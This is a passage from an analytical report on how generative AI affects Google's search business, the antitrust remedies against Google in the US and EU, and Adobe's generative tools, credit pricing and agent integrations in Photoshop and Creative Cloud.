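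The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a search. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, compared 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT prompts in July 2025 with 13.7 billion daily Google searches. The Google number comes from a company figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, dated January 2025. Ahrefs also cited research that sorted ChatGPT conversations by purpose. Applying those shares to the daily totals gives very different answers:

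| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Prompts per day | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Prompts that ask for information or advice | 1.3 billion | 9% |
| Prompts that purely look something up | 0.6 billion | 4% |

Ahrefs settled on 12%. Fry's rule is stricter than counting every prompt, so his 20% implies rapid growth since then. A fifth of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches is about 2.7 billion web searches a day, or 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, who each sent an average of about 26 messages of any kind a week. Fry's figure is therefore possible only if most messages now lead to a web search or people use ChatGPT considerably more than they did then. If Google's volume has grown since January 2025, ChatGPT would need even more searches to reach 20%.

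People who leave Google Search for a chatbot may switch to Google's own, Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT could lose share and still add users because the market was growing. Gemini's gain supports the idea that owning a popular assistant protects Google.

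### ChatGPT starts selling ads

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT ads in the United States in February 2026. Only users on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go, see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By the end of August, OpenAI was selling ads in more than 40 countries to tens of thousands of advertisers.

Google advertisers have traditionally bid on keywords, whereas ChatGPT's system selects ads based on the conversation. Someone planning a new kitchen might mention her budget, the size of the room and a dislike of gas cookers over several messages. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a specially built language model interprets what she wants from the whole exchange, holds an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. Depending on the country and her settings, the system may also use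 her earlier activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and does not show advertisers private conversations.

This could make a ChatGPT ad more relevant than one based on a three-word search. It also puts OpenAI in competition with the Gemini tools Google now uses to infer what a searcher wants. Google's advantage is that more advertisers bid in each auction. If only one kitchen company bids for the ChatGPT ad, OpenAI has few ads to match to the woman's detailed description and no second bidder to raise the price.

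In less than 200 days, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT ads at a rate of $1 billion a year, though it had received much less than that by August. Google Search & other earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $253 billion at an annual rate, so ChatGPT's ad revenue was about 0.4% of Google's. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, it earns roughly one-fiftieth as much from each. That comparison somewhat overstates Google's lead, because many ChatGPT users see no ads and OpenAI has been selling them for less than a year.

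Advertisers moving their money to ChatGPT can't explain much of Google's slowdown in that quarter. The drop in growth from 17% to 12% was worth about $2.8 billion. At August's rate, ChatGPT's ads brought in $250 million a quarter, which is less than a tenth of that drop even if all the money would otherwise have gone to Google. But Google can also lose sales that don't appear in OpenAI's revenue, such as when someone chooses a hotel in a ChatGPT conversation that carries no ads.

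### What advertisers can't yet tell

Advertisers had reason to hesitate at first, because they could not easily check what they were buying. Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had promised independent measurement and the option to pay only when a customer takes a specific action, but had given no date for either. OpenAI also kept complete control over where ads appeared. But that month it introduced per-click bidding and a tool that lets small businesses buy ads directly.

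By August, most campaigns paid per click or aimed their bids at a result such as a sale, and OpenAI was working with more than 50 technology and measurement partners. It gave the example of an online retailer whose ads returned three times what they cost. If that figure refers to sales, the retailer could still have lost money on the ads. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for its goods would make 90 cents from $3 of sales, and so lose 10 cents on every dollar it spent on ads. Some of those customers might also have bought without seeing an ad, and OpenAI presumably picked an unusually successful advertiser for its announcement.

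ChatGPT users usually get an answer and stop there, which is another obstacle for a business that charges per click. In Shi and colleagues' data, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, and 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never clicked through to one. The ChatGPT rate was 9.5% when people were also browsing consumer brands' websites, so shoppers may be more willing to click through. These figures predate ChatGPT's ads and cover only computers.

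OpenAI could show more ads, but users might then trust the answers less or move to an assistant without ads. In March OpenAI (2026) reported no effect on its measures of trust and said that few people dismissed the ads. Fry said in November that advertising had not reduced use of the product. Both statements come from the company selling the ads, and there were still few ads. The pictures of sponsored products that OpenAI announced in October should be a stronger test, since its ads had previously shown only names, logos and links.

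### Are the valuable searches moving?

Most of the searches that moved to chatbots in 2022 and 2023 were probably not the ones that earned Google money. Padilla and colleagues observed what people typed into search engines and found that questions and other informational searches fell, while searches for just a well-known website's name, such as "reddit", did not. People saw about 15 search ads a week before taking up a chatbot, and that number did not fall significantly afterwards. However, the study counted ads shown, and Google earns money from clicks. Chatbots were also poor shopping assistants at the time because most could not check current prices.

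Newer evidence is less favourable to Google. Shopping rose from 7.8% to 9.8% of ChatGPT prompts between January and June 2025 in a sample analysed by the consultancy Bain. Total prompts in the sample rose by nearly 70%, so shopping prompts roughly doubled. That growth started from a small base, and people who ask ChatGPT about a product may also search for it on Google. Gholami and colleagues classed only 3.2% of the chatbot conversations in their 2025 data as attempts to complete an action such as a purchase.

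Shi and colleagues looked for the same shift in traffic from search engines. After the February launch, visits from search engines to consumer brands' own websites fell by about 27% among the households that gained ChatGPT Search, and visits to online tools fell by 46%. With a different statistical method, both declines shrank to about 10%, and neither was clearly different from zero. Visits from search engines to marketplaces such as Amazon showed no decline under either method. These results only weakly suggest that some product searches are leaving Google.

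ChatGPT could reduce what Google earns from search ads even if commercial queries are still growing, as Google says, because some of these queries are worth much more than others. Someone buying running shoes might once have searched for "best running shoes for flat feet", where a dozen brands and shops compete for the click. If she asks ChatGPT instead and it recommends a brand, she may then type that brand's name into Google. Google still records a commercial search and may still sell an ad, but fewer advertisers are likely to bid for that click, which lowers its price and could remove most of the query's value to Google.

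## Bing, default settings and the antitrust orders against Google

ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users without being the default search engine on any major browser. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, also had OpenAI's technology and was the default on Windows computers, yet few people left Google for it. Comparing the two helps to separate the effect of AI on Google's success from the effect of its position on phones and browsers.

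### Bing had the model first

Microsoft announced a version of Bing built on an OpenAI frontier model in February 2023, three months before Google began testing AI summaries. *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of how Google's share varies between types of search, noted that Bing did not appear to be taking users from Google, although some observers had expected it to.

The web analytics company StatCounter estimates search engines' market shares from the visits they send to a large sample of websites. On this measure, Bing had about 3% of the world market in January 2023, 3.4% that December and about 4% in 2025. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), the design for an experiment on why people use Google, cites a StatCounter figure of 92% for Google's share in 2023.

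StatCounter does not count a search if the user reads the chatbot's answer and never opens a link. Bing's use may have grown more than these figures show, but StatCounter has also undercounted Google searches for the same reason since Google introduced AI Overviews.

Bing is an imperfect test of how a frontier model fares without distribution. Microsoft at first limited the chatbot to people on a waiting list who used its Edge browser, and Google soon had a similar product. Bing also had some distribution through Windows, though very little on phones. Its record suggests that a few months' lead in AI won't persuade many people to change search engines. ChatGPT grew without a default position, so Bing's record doesn't show that an AI product needs one to succeed.

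### Paying people to leave Google

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers. Participants joined in March and April 2024, and 1,461 completed the study. About 96% of them used Google. For two months after they joined, a browser extension recorded where they searched.

The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups. The control group only learned how to change its bookmarks. Another group had to choose a default search engine and received step-by-step help in setting it. A third could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to change it back. The largest group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default. The table leaves out people for whom the researchers altered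 Bing's results or ads:

| Offer to Google users | Bing's share during the offer | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| A choice of default, with help | – | 2.5% |
| Payment for two days on Bing | 73% | 40% |
| Payment for two weeks on Bing | 60% | 22% |

Requiring people to choose a search engine had little effect. Only 1.2% of the Google users who had to choose picked Bing, while 14% of the Bing users picked Google. Allcott and colleagues conclude that putting a choice screen on every device might even increase Google's share.

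Paying people to use Bing had a much larger effect. Bing's share reached 31% among those offered just $1, which means many Google users cared little which search engine they used. Even at $25, the share was only 74%, so some users strongly preferred Google.

After the two weeks, 33% of those who had switched for $10 chose to stay with Bing. In a later survey of people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. People who had switched for only two days more often stayed by accident. Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

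The participants also compared the two companies' AI chat features on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Google users who accepted $10 averaged −0.34 before trying Bing and about +0.30 afterwards. A year after Microsoft added OpenAI's model, these people still assumed Google's AI was better, and they changed their minds after using Bing. This evidence comes from only 156 people, who continued to prefer Google overall.

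### Quality, inattention and unfamiliarity

Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate why people stay with Google. The effort of changing a setting turned out to be negligible, but they estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Other users do consider it but underestimate Bing because they have never used it. The researchers then simulated several changes to the American desktop market, where Bing started with 11%:

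| Change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen in Google's Chrome browser | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs about quality | +13 points | Gain of $6 a year each |
| Bing as the first default everywhere, then a choice screen | +15 points | Almost none |
| Bing as the permanent default everywhere | +39 points | Loss of $73 a year each |
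| Google shares data on searches and clicks with Bing | Almost none | Almost none |

With every obstacle removed, Google's share would fall from 89% to 76%. By this estimate, about a seventh of its share depends on inattention and unfamiliarity, and most of the rest on people preferring Google. That preference may partly be habit, though, since using Bing for two weeks changed some people's minds.

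Better search results may not persuade many users to switch search engines either. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's links on each page. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If users tolerate results that bad, a modestly better AI model probably won't win many of them from a rival. However, a chatbot offers a different kind of answer, and the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to chatbots.

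The study did not cover phones, where changing the default could be harder, and it compared Google only with Bing. Microsoft supplied data for it, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. Most of the study took place before the American launch of AI Overviews, so the loyalty it measured owed little to generative AI, though Google may need AI to keep the position it had already built.

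### What the American court ordered

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads that accompany the results. He accepted that Google had built an excellent search engine. But Google also paid about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, under agreements that covered about half of American searches. This left rivals with too few users to improve their products and compete for the same default positions.

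The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, end its default agreements with companies such as Apple and share data with rivals for ten years, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Mehta's decision of September 2025 gave the government much less:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| End to payments for default positions | Refused, but Google may not demand exclusivity |
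| Ten years of data sharing | Granted in part, under an order lasting six years |

Qualifying competitors can get part of Google's index of the web and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. Google must also sell them search results for a limited time while they develop their own. In December 2025 Mehta limited default agreements to one year, so rivals get a regular chance to bid.

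Generative AI made Mehta reluctant to intervene heavily in a market that was already changing. He thought AI companies had more money and better technology than any search rival Google had faced in years, except perhaps Microsoft. But he also saw a danger that Google would use the same tactics to dominate AI assistants, so he applied the ban on exclusive agreements to the Gemini app and let AI companies qualify for the data. He worried that a payment ban would hurt Apple and smaller browser makers that depend on Google's money, but left open the possibility of one later if competition did not recover.

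In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that judges found Google guilty and then left it with the means it used to break the law. He cites a separate case on advertising technology, in which another judge refused in September 2026 to break up that part of Google's business. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

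Both sides have appealed Mehta's rulings. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the 2024 finding. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government defends that finding but objects to Google continuing to share ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case want a ban on payments for default positions on phones. They argue that without one, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

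The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported. They disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google has told the district court that the enforcers' latest proposals go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. More than a year after the decision, there is still little evidence of how the order works in practice.

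### Search data for rivals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines since March 2024. Google's first offer attracted almost no interest. Rivals received the data once a quarter, when it was 4.5 months old on average. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

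This rule protected privacy, because an unusual query can identify the person who typed it. But the rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. A small search engine can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather Paris", but it needs help with questions they rarely ask, such as how to replace a particular valve in a twenty-year-old boiler.

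On 16 July 2026, the Commission set new terms that require Google to share much of the data it uses to improve its search engine, including queries, the order of results and what users clicked. Google must first remove account details, rare words and very long queries, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The data will be at least seven days old. Google can charge its additional costs plus a reasonable return, and each recipient can have access for up to five years.

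AI chatbots that search the web can now qualify to receive Google's search data, although Google had resisted including them. They can use the data to find better pages for their answers, but not to train general-purpose models or systematically copy Google's results. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. Independent auditors will check every recipient's safeguards. Sharing starts in January 2027.

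Google objects that Europeans' private searches will reach unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The Commission relies on contracts and audits to make identification very unlikely, and does not claim that altering the data is enough to make it anonymous. Users' privacy will therefore depend partly on how well recipients comply.

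It is unclear how much the data will help. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches on which Bing users click a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this their most speculative finding. The click rate rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If this pattern holds for much smaller search engines, a newcomer with a hundredth of Bing's data should gain considerably more than Bing would, because it is two tenfold increases behind Bing.

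A second European order may matter more to AI companies. It requires Google to let other assistants respond to a voice command on Android phones and carry out tasks inside apps, such as booking a taxi. About 60% of EU phone users have Android, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), and Gemini currently has more access to their phones than its rivals do. Users should notice the changes from July 2027.

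### Gemini on other companies' phones

Google's distribution agreements now cover its AI as well as its search engine. A Google executive testified in 2025 that the company had begun paying Samsung to install the Gemini app on Samsung phones. Like the old search deals, the agreement puts a Google product in front of users.

Apple's agreement is different. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of its assistant, Siri. It runs on Google's Gemini models but isn't the Gemini product (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*), so iPhone owners still talk to Siri.

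Joux (2026), in *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* ("Apple joins with Alphabet to build Gemini into iPhones"), calls the agreement a risky bet for Apple because it puts Gemini on both of the main kinds of smartphone. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warns that Apple's dependence gives Google leverage. But Apple stays in direct contact with its customers, and it could replace an unbranded model without making them learn a new product. The agreement shows that Google can sell its model to a demanding buyer. It does much less to protect Google Search, and a better Siri could answer questions that people now type into Google.

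Apple has reason to be careful about that, because it earns money from those searches, and neither it nor Google earns anything when Siri answers a question without an ad. Evidence in the American case put Apple's share of the ad revenue from Google searches in Safari, its web browser, at 36%, according to MacTechNews' *Bremst Googles KI-Suche Apples Milliardengeschäft in der Dienste-Sparte?* ("Is Google's AI search slowing Apple's billion-dollar services business?"). The companies have not disclosed the current rate.

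The arrangement also exposes Apple to Google's recent slowdown, since Google pays Apple less if AI Mode brings in less from Safari users. The Information's *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown* reported that Apple's services revenue growth had already slowed. Apple may therefore want more from Google for the default position just as searches become less profitable, or be more willing to consider an AI company's offer.

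### Have chatbots made strong orders unnecessary?

The orders have not visibly weakened Google so far, and growth in its queries had sped up by October 2026. Allcott and colleagues' simulations suggest one reason to expect modest effects. The changes that moved the most users gave people experience with another search engine, which neither the American nor the European order requires. Both orders rely heavily on data sharing, which had almost no effect when simulated, although the simulations tested its value to Bing and not to an AI start-up.

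A ban on payments would be a much stronger remedy, but Google might make more money under it. If Google still pays Apple 36% of the search revenue it earns through Safari, it keeps 64%. If a ban ended the payments and Apple kept Google as the default anyway, Google would keep all of that revenue. It could then lose up to 36% of it before it was worse off than it is now.

The simulations give some idea of the possible losses, although they cover American desktop computers, not iPhones. If Apple offered a choice screen and Google lost 1.3 percentage points of its 89% share, Google would keep nearly 99% of what it earns now. If Apple made Bing the permanent default and Google lost 39 points, it would keep only 56%. The effect of a ban on Google's payments would therefore depend mainly on which default Apple then chose. Google's willingness to pay so much suggests that it fears the second outcome,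 as one would expect from Gilbert and Newbery's argument about market leaders.

Mehta's view that AI companies could compete without such a ban has some support. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search-like queries have reached about a fifth of Google's volume, far more than Bing gained from its AI features by StatCounter's measure. Chatbots have probably taken more questions from Google than any court order has. But OpenAI still earns very little from search advertising, and it evidently believes distribution remains important. The head of ChatGPT testified in 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if the court made Google sell it.

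Strong orders now seem easier to justify for AI assistants than for search engines. Most people who use Google Search appear to prefer it to Bing, and forcing a different default on them would make many worse off. Fewer people have settled on an assistant, so early defaults could decide which ones they try. Google controls both Android and one of the assistants competing on it, and the European order will not change what Android users can do until July 2027.

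## Generative tools inside Photoshop and Creative Cloud

Google can put its AI in front of people by paying for default positions on phones and browsers. Adobe's nearest equivalent is the software designers already use. Since 2023, Adobe has added generative AI to that software, so designers can use a model without leaving the file they are working on. This helps most when a generated picture needs more editing.

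### One edit, step by step

Suppose a photographer has a good portrait of a woman in a park, but the client wants the litter bin beside her replaced with a wooden bench.

The photographer first selects the bin. Photoshop can outline an object automatically, and she widens the selection to include the bin's shadow because Generative Fill changes only the selected area. She then types "weathered wooden bench" and chooses a model. Photoshop sends the selected area and some of the surrounding picture to a server so the model can match the park's perspective and light.

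She gets three versions by default, as the Photoshop teacher Aaron Nace explains in *The Ultimate Guide to Generative Credits in Photoshop & Lightroom* (2026). Photoshop puts the bench on a new layer, which works like a transparent sheet on top of the photograph, so she can bring back the bin by hiding the layer.

The bench she likes best has a leg that covers the woman's shoe. The new layer comes with a mask, a black-and-white image that controls which parts of the layer are visible. She paints over the leg in black on the mask, and the shoe reappears. If the bench looks too bright, she can darken that layer alone. She could also use Harmonize, which adjusts the light, colour and shadows of an added object to match the background.

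### What the file adds to a generated picture

An image generator usually returns a flat picture, with everything on one layer. If a client wants a bench in the picture to be darker, the designer has to select the bench or ask the model to redraw it, which may change something else. In a layered Photoshop file where the bench has its own layer, she can darken it with one slider, and a colleague can later open the file and move the bench.

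Print work adds other requirements. Printing presses commonly use four inks, which can't reproduce every colour on a screen, so Photoshop lets designers preview and correct the result before printing. Images also need enough pixels, since at the usual 300 dots per inch, a picture 1,000 pixels wide prints only about three inches across. Logos usually need to be vector graphics, which Illustrator can produce.

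These advantages apply mainly to pictures that people will revise, print or reuse, and they may shrink as models get better at changing one object without altering the rest. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) added such tools to its Firefly application, which is simpler than Photoshop.

### Where Firefly's pictures come from

Generative Fill can run on Firefly or on another company's model. Firefly's main selling point is Adobe's promise to train it only on licensed and public-domain material. The licensed material includes pictures from Adobe Stock, where contributors upload images that Adobe licenses to customers. Adobe pays contributors for training on their work, and says it doesn't train on subscribers' personal files.

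Critics have challenged this account because Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures, and some made with other companies' generators ended up in Firefly's training data. MarTech's *Legal risks loom for Firefly users* reported that the discovery had made corporate marketers worry about lawsuits. If those generators were trained on unlicensed art, Firefly may have been trained on it indirectly. This weakens the claim that Firefly avoids the copyright problem altogether, though it doesn't mean that any particular Firefly picture infringes copyright.

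In another dispute in 2024, many users feared that Adobe would train AI on their work after its terms said that it might access their content "through both automated and manual methods". Adobe replied that it did not train Firefly on customer content, according to ITPro's *Adobe clarifies new terms of service after AI model training concerns*.

Generative AI is also hurting Adobe Stock, the library that Firefly was trained on. In March 2026, Adobe told investors that its traditional Stock business had declined more steeply than expected, as the shift to generated images came faster than planned. Contributors who earn less will probably upload less, which would leave Adobe with fewer new licensed pictures for training. Google has a similar problem with the publishers whose pages supply its AI answers, though Adobe at least pays its contributors.

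### The promise to cover legal claims

Adobe offers business customers an indemnity, under which it agrees to take over their legal defence and pay damages for certain types of claim (Adobe, 2023). If a drinks company put a Firefly picture on its posters and an illustrator sued for copying, Adobe would pay for the defence and any damages, provided the claim met the conditions.

A company gets Adobe's indemnity only if its plan includes it, so an individual with a personal Photoshop subscription isn't covered. The image must come from an eligible Firefly feature that is no longer in beta. Adobe (2024) also ties the indemnity to specific "export events", when a user takes the finished image out of the software.

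Editing generated output could complicate an indemnity claim. In separate terms for its marketing products, Adobe covers only unmodified output and excludes claims that arise from combining it with other material. Those terms don't govern Creative Cloud, but customers should check their contracts for similar limits, because nearly everything Generative Fill produces becomes part of the customer's own photograph.

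In May 2026, Adobe (2026) extended legal cover to Google's and OpenAI's image and video models on certain corporate licences. The cover excludes beta versions and all other partners' models. Adobe did not choose the training data for the Google and OpenAI models, so it is accepting legal risk that it can't control through training. Catalini and colleagues expected that willingness to accept liability would stay valuable as AI made other things cheap. But Google and OpenAI can make similar promises to large customers directly, so the cover alone may not keep those customers with Adobe.

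### Models that know one company's products

A general image model can draw a bottle but may get a particular brand's label wrong, so Adobe lets companies train private versions of Firefly on their own pictures. Customers had made more than 2,500 of these custom models by March 2026. Adobe sells the most extensive version, Firefly Foundry, to large brands and media companies.

Smaller customers can try a beta version, which charges 500 credits for training and 20 for each picture, according to Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*. Extra credits cost about half a cent each, so training costs about $2.50 and a picture about 10 cents.

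Redress Compliance, a software-licensing consultancy, warns in *How Adobe Firefly Is Deployed in Enterprise Environments* that custom models can lock companies in to Adobe. This lock-in is probably weaker than the kind created by an archive of layered files, because a company keeps its training pictures and could give them to another developer. But it would lose the time its staff had spent testing the model and getting its output approved.

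### Why Adobe sells its rivals' models

By November 2026, Adobe's partners included Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Kuaishou (which makes Kling) and ByteDance. Adobe says that users asked for more choice and that it selects models using independent benchmarks and its own tests. This implies that Firefly isn't the best model for every job. On Adobe's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Shantanu Narayen, then the chief executive, argued that each model has its own visual style and that Adobe could let customers choose between them without "the friction of switching between workflows and platforms".

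Some new Photoshop tools depend on these partners. Generative Restyle, which Adobe launched in November, lets users type an edit and adjust its strength with a slider, for example to make a summer garden look slightly or completely autumnal. Adobe provides the slider, but a Google video model, Veo 3.1 Fast, generates the images, presumably because a short clip supplies the stages between one look and the other.

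Large companies that get all these models through Adobe don't need a separate agreement with each developer, and on certain plans their administrators can decide which staff may use which model. This control matters for the Chinese models, because Adobe has to send prompts and reference files to their developers. Adobe says its contracts forbid model developers from training on this material.

The arrangement leaves Adobe dependent on its suppliers' decisions. Adobe added Google's Gemini 2.5 image model, better known as Nano Banana, to Photoshop in October 2025. Less than a year later, Adobe began removing the model from its applications because Google was retiring it. Newer Google models were already available in Photoshop, but anyone who relied on the old one had to adjust. Adobe can also buy a supplier, as it did with Topaz Labs, whose models enlarge and sharpen pictures.

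### Who earns what from a generated picture

At the prices in Adobe's *CREDIT ADD-ON PLANS*, 2,000 extra credits cost $9.99 a month. This makes it possible to convert Adobe's credit charges into approximate prices. The Firefly charges date from April 2026 and the others from November:

| What the user makes | Model's developer | Credits | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Fill with Firefly | Adobe | 1 | $0.005 |
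| Picture with GPT Image 2, medium resolution | OpenAI | 20 | $0.10 |
| Picture with Nano Banana Pro | Google | 40 | $0.20 |
| Five seconds of Kling 3.0 video with sound | Kuaishou | 175 | $0.88 |
| Five seconds of Veo 3.1 video | Google | 250 | $1.25 |
| Five seconds of Firefly video | Adobe | 500 | $2.50 |
| Five seconds of Seedance 2.5 video | ByteDance | 1,150 | $5.75 |

All the videos are in 1080p. Adobe charges far more for a picture from a partner's model than for a Firefly fill, which makes sense if it has to pay the partner. But it charges twice as much for Firefly video as for Google's, so credit prices must depend on more than suppliers' fees. Adobe marks the Veo and Nano Banana Pro prices as temporary, and may be accepting a low profit on them to attract users.

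Adobe doesn't publish what it pays its partners. If Google charged Adobe 12 cents for a picture that costs the user 40 credits, or 20 cents, Adobe would keep 8 cents to cover its other costs and profit.

The 8 cents is a small price for a professional designer. If she bought the picture directly from Google, she would have to export her image, upload it, download the result and line it up with her file. If her time was worth $30 an hour, two minutes of this would cost her $1. But someone with no layered file to return to would save almost nothing by using Adobe's workflow.

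Adobe can also make its model suppliers compete. Its software can now choose a model automatically based on the job. Anil Chakravarthy, who became chief executive on 1 December 2026, calls this "intelligent routing", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Commoditised models help an application maker in this way because, if two models produce equally good results, Adobe can send the work to the cheaper one. Adobe loses that advantage when one supplier is clearly better and users ask for its model by name.

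### How credits pass on the cost

Before generative AI, an extra hour of Photoshop use cost Adobe almost nothing because the program ran on the customer's computer. Generating a picture uses a server, and Adobe may also have to pay a supplier. Adobe says credits "reflect the additional cost and value" of generative features. Credits also let Adobe charge heavy users more without raising everyone's subscription price.

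Creative Cloud Pro, the main bundle, includes 4,000 credits a month for premium features, which include video and partner models. That is enough for 100 pictures with Nano Banana Pro. At the invented supplier price of 12 cents a picture, a subscriber who used all the credits would cost Adobe $12 a month, while one who made 20 pictures would cost $2.40. Unused credits expire each month, so Adobe's profit on the plan depends partly on subscribers leaving some unused.

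If Google raised its price to 16 cents a picture, Adobe could increase its charge from 40 credits to 53. The subscription price would stay the same, but the allowance would cover only 75 pictures, so Adobe would still owe Google at most $12.

Allowances on cheaper plans have become much tighter. In June 2024, Adobe tracked credit use but mostly didn't enforce the limits, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s AI Tools in Photoshop and Lightroom To Be Limited* (2024). PetaPixel's *Adobe is Now Tracking Generative Credit Use* (2025) reports that enforcement began in mid-2025. Photoshop-only subscriptions taken out before 17 June 2025 include 500 credits a month, while later ones include 25.

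Those 25 credits may cover only eight attempts at Generative Fill. Adobe lists the tool with Firefly at one credit per generation, but Nace counts each of the three versions separately. Failed attempts also use credits. Photoshop-only subscribers also reach a paywall after a few free trials of a partner model, and Adobe then offers them Creative Cloud Pro or extra credits.

According to the earlier prediction table, a company whose product AI has strengthened can charge more and still attract new customers. The credit system fits the prediction about charging more, but it also gives occasional users a good reason to try a free image generator.

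Much of Photoshop's AI doesn't use credits. Nace points out that tools that analyse a picture, such as those that select a person or mask the sky, are free and handle most of a normal edit. He advises using them first and saving the expensive models for the final version.

### Agents in Photoshop, and Photoshop in chatbots

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, whereas Generative Fill performs a single step. Adobe (2026) announced its Creative Agent in April 2026, and in June began adding it to Photoshop, Premiere and other programs as a chat sidebar. A user might have it retouch forty portraits in the same way, then check the results. Adobe charges for the agent's work through credits.

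The Creative Agent is also available inside ChatGPT and Claude, and in June Adobe (2026) said versions for Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini would follow soon. This could bring Adobe customers who would never have opened Photoshop. But ChatGPT can make and edit pictures itself, so Adobe's tools have to do something OpenAI's model doesn't do well enough. OpenAI also controls how easily ChatGPT users can find Adobe's tools.

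At its annual conference on 10 November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed a way for outside agents to operate its desktop programs. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software. An agent could read a client's brief in Google Docs, edit the Photoshop file on the designer's own computer and post the result in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The layers would remain editable, so the designer could correct the work by hand.

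Adobe announced a great deal that day, but customers could not yet use all of it:

| Announcement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creative Agent in Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign and After Effects | Available |
| Firefly Design, a single canvas for pictures, animation, 3D and print | Beta |
| Firefly Graph, for building repeatable workflows | Beta |
| Firefly Builder, which turns designs into working prototypes | Private beta |
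| Agents that continue recurring work in the background | Preview |
| Outside agents working in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects | Preview, with a private beta planned for early 2027 |

The last item could matter most for Adobe's durability. Ely Greenfield, the company's chief technology officer, explained the decision to the French technology site Clubic. The title of the resulting article, Guyot (2026), *« Vous restez notre client »* ("You remain our customer"), sums up the case for it. An agent that edits files with Photoshop still needs a copy of the program, so Adobe should keep the subscription even if the designer works mostly through Claude.

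However, the designer would then need less of the skill that makes leaving Photoshop difficult. She would give her instructions to Claude, and could give the same ones if Claude worked in a competing program. An agent that can open and edit years of layered files could help convert them for a rival program, although fonts and special effects might not transfer. Adobe might also lose some credit revenue if customers paid Anthropic or OpenAI for planning work that the Creative Agent would otherwise do. Guyot notes that open questions include how much outside agents will be able to do and on what terms.

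Adobe may have little choice but to let other companies' agents work in Photoshop. Agents can already operate many programs by looking at the screen and clicking, and a design program that supported them could win over users who want to delegate. It is safer for Adobe to have these agents working in Photoshop than in a competitor's product.

### Do the tools make customers faster or more loyal?

People are using Adobe's generative tools. Adobe had counted 29 billion generations by September 2025, and generative credit use grew by more than 45% in one quarter in early 2026. In June 2026, Adobe reported "record AI usage" in its main creative applications but didn't give a number.

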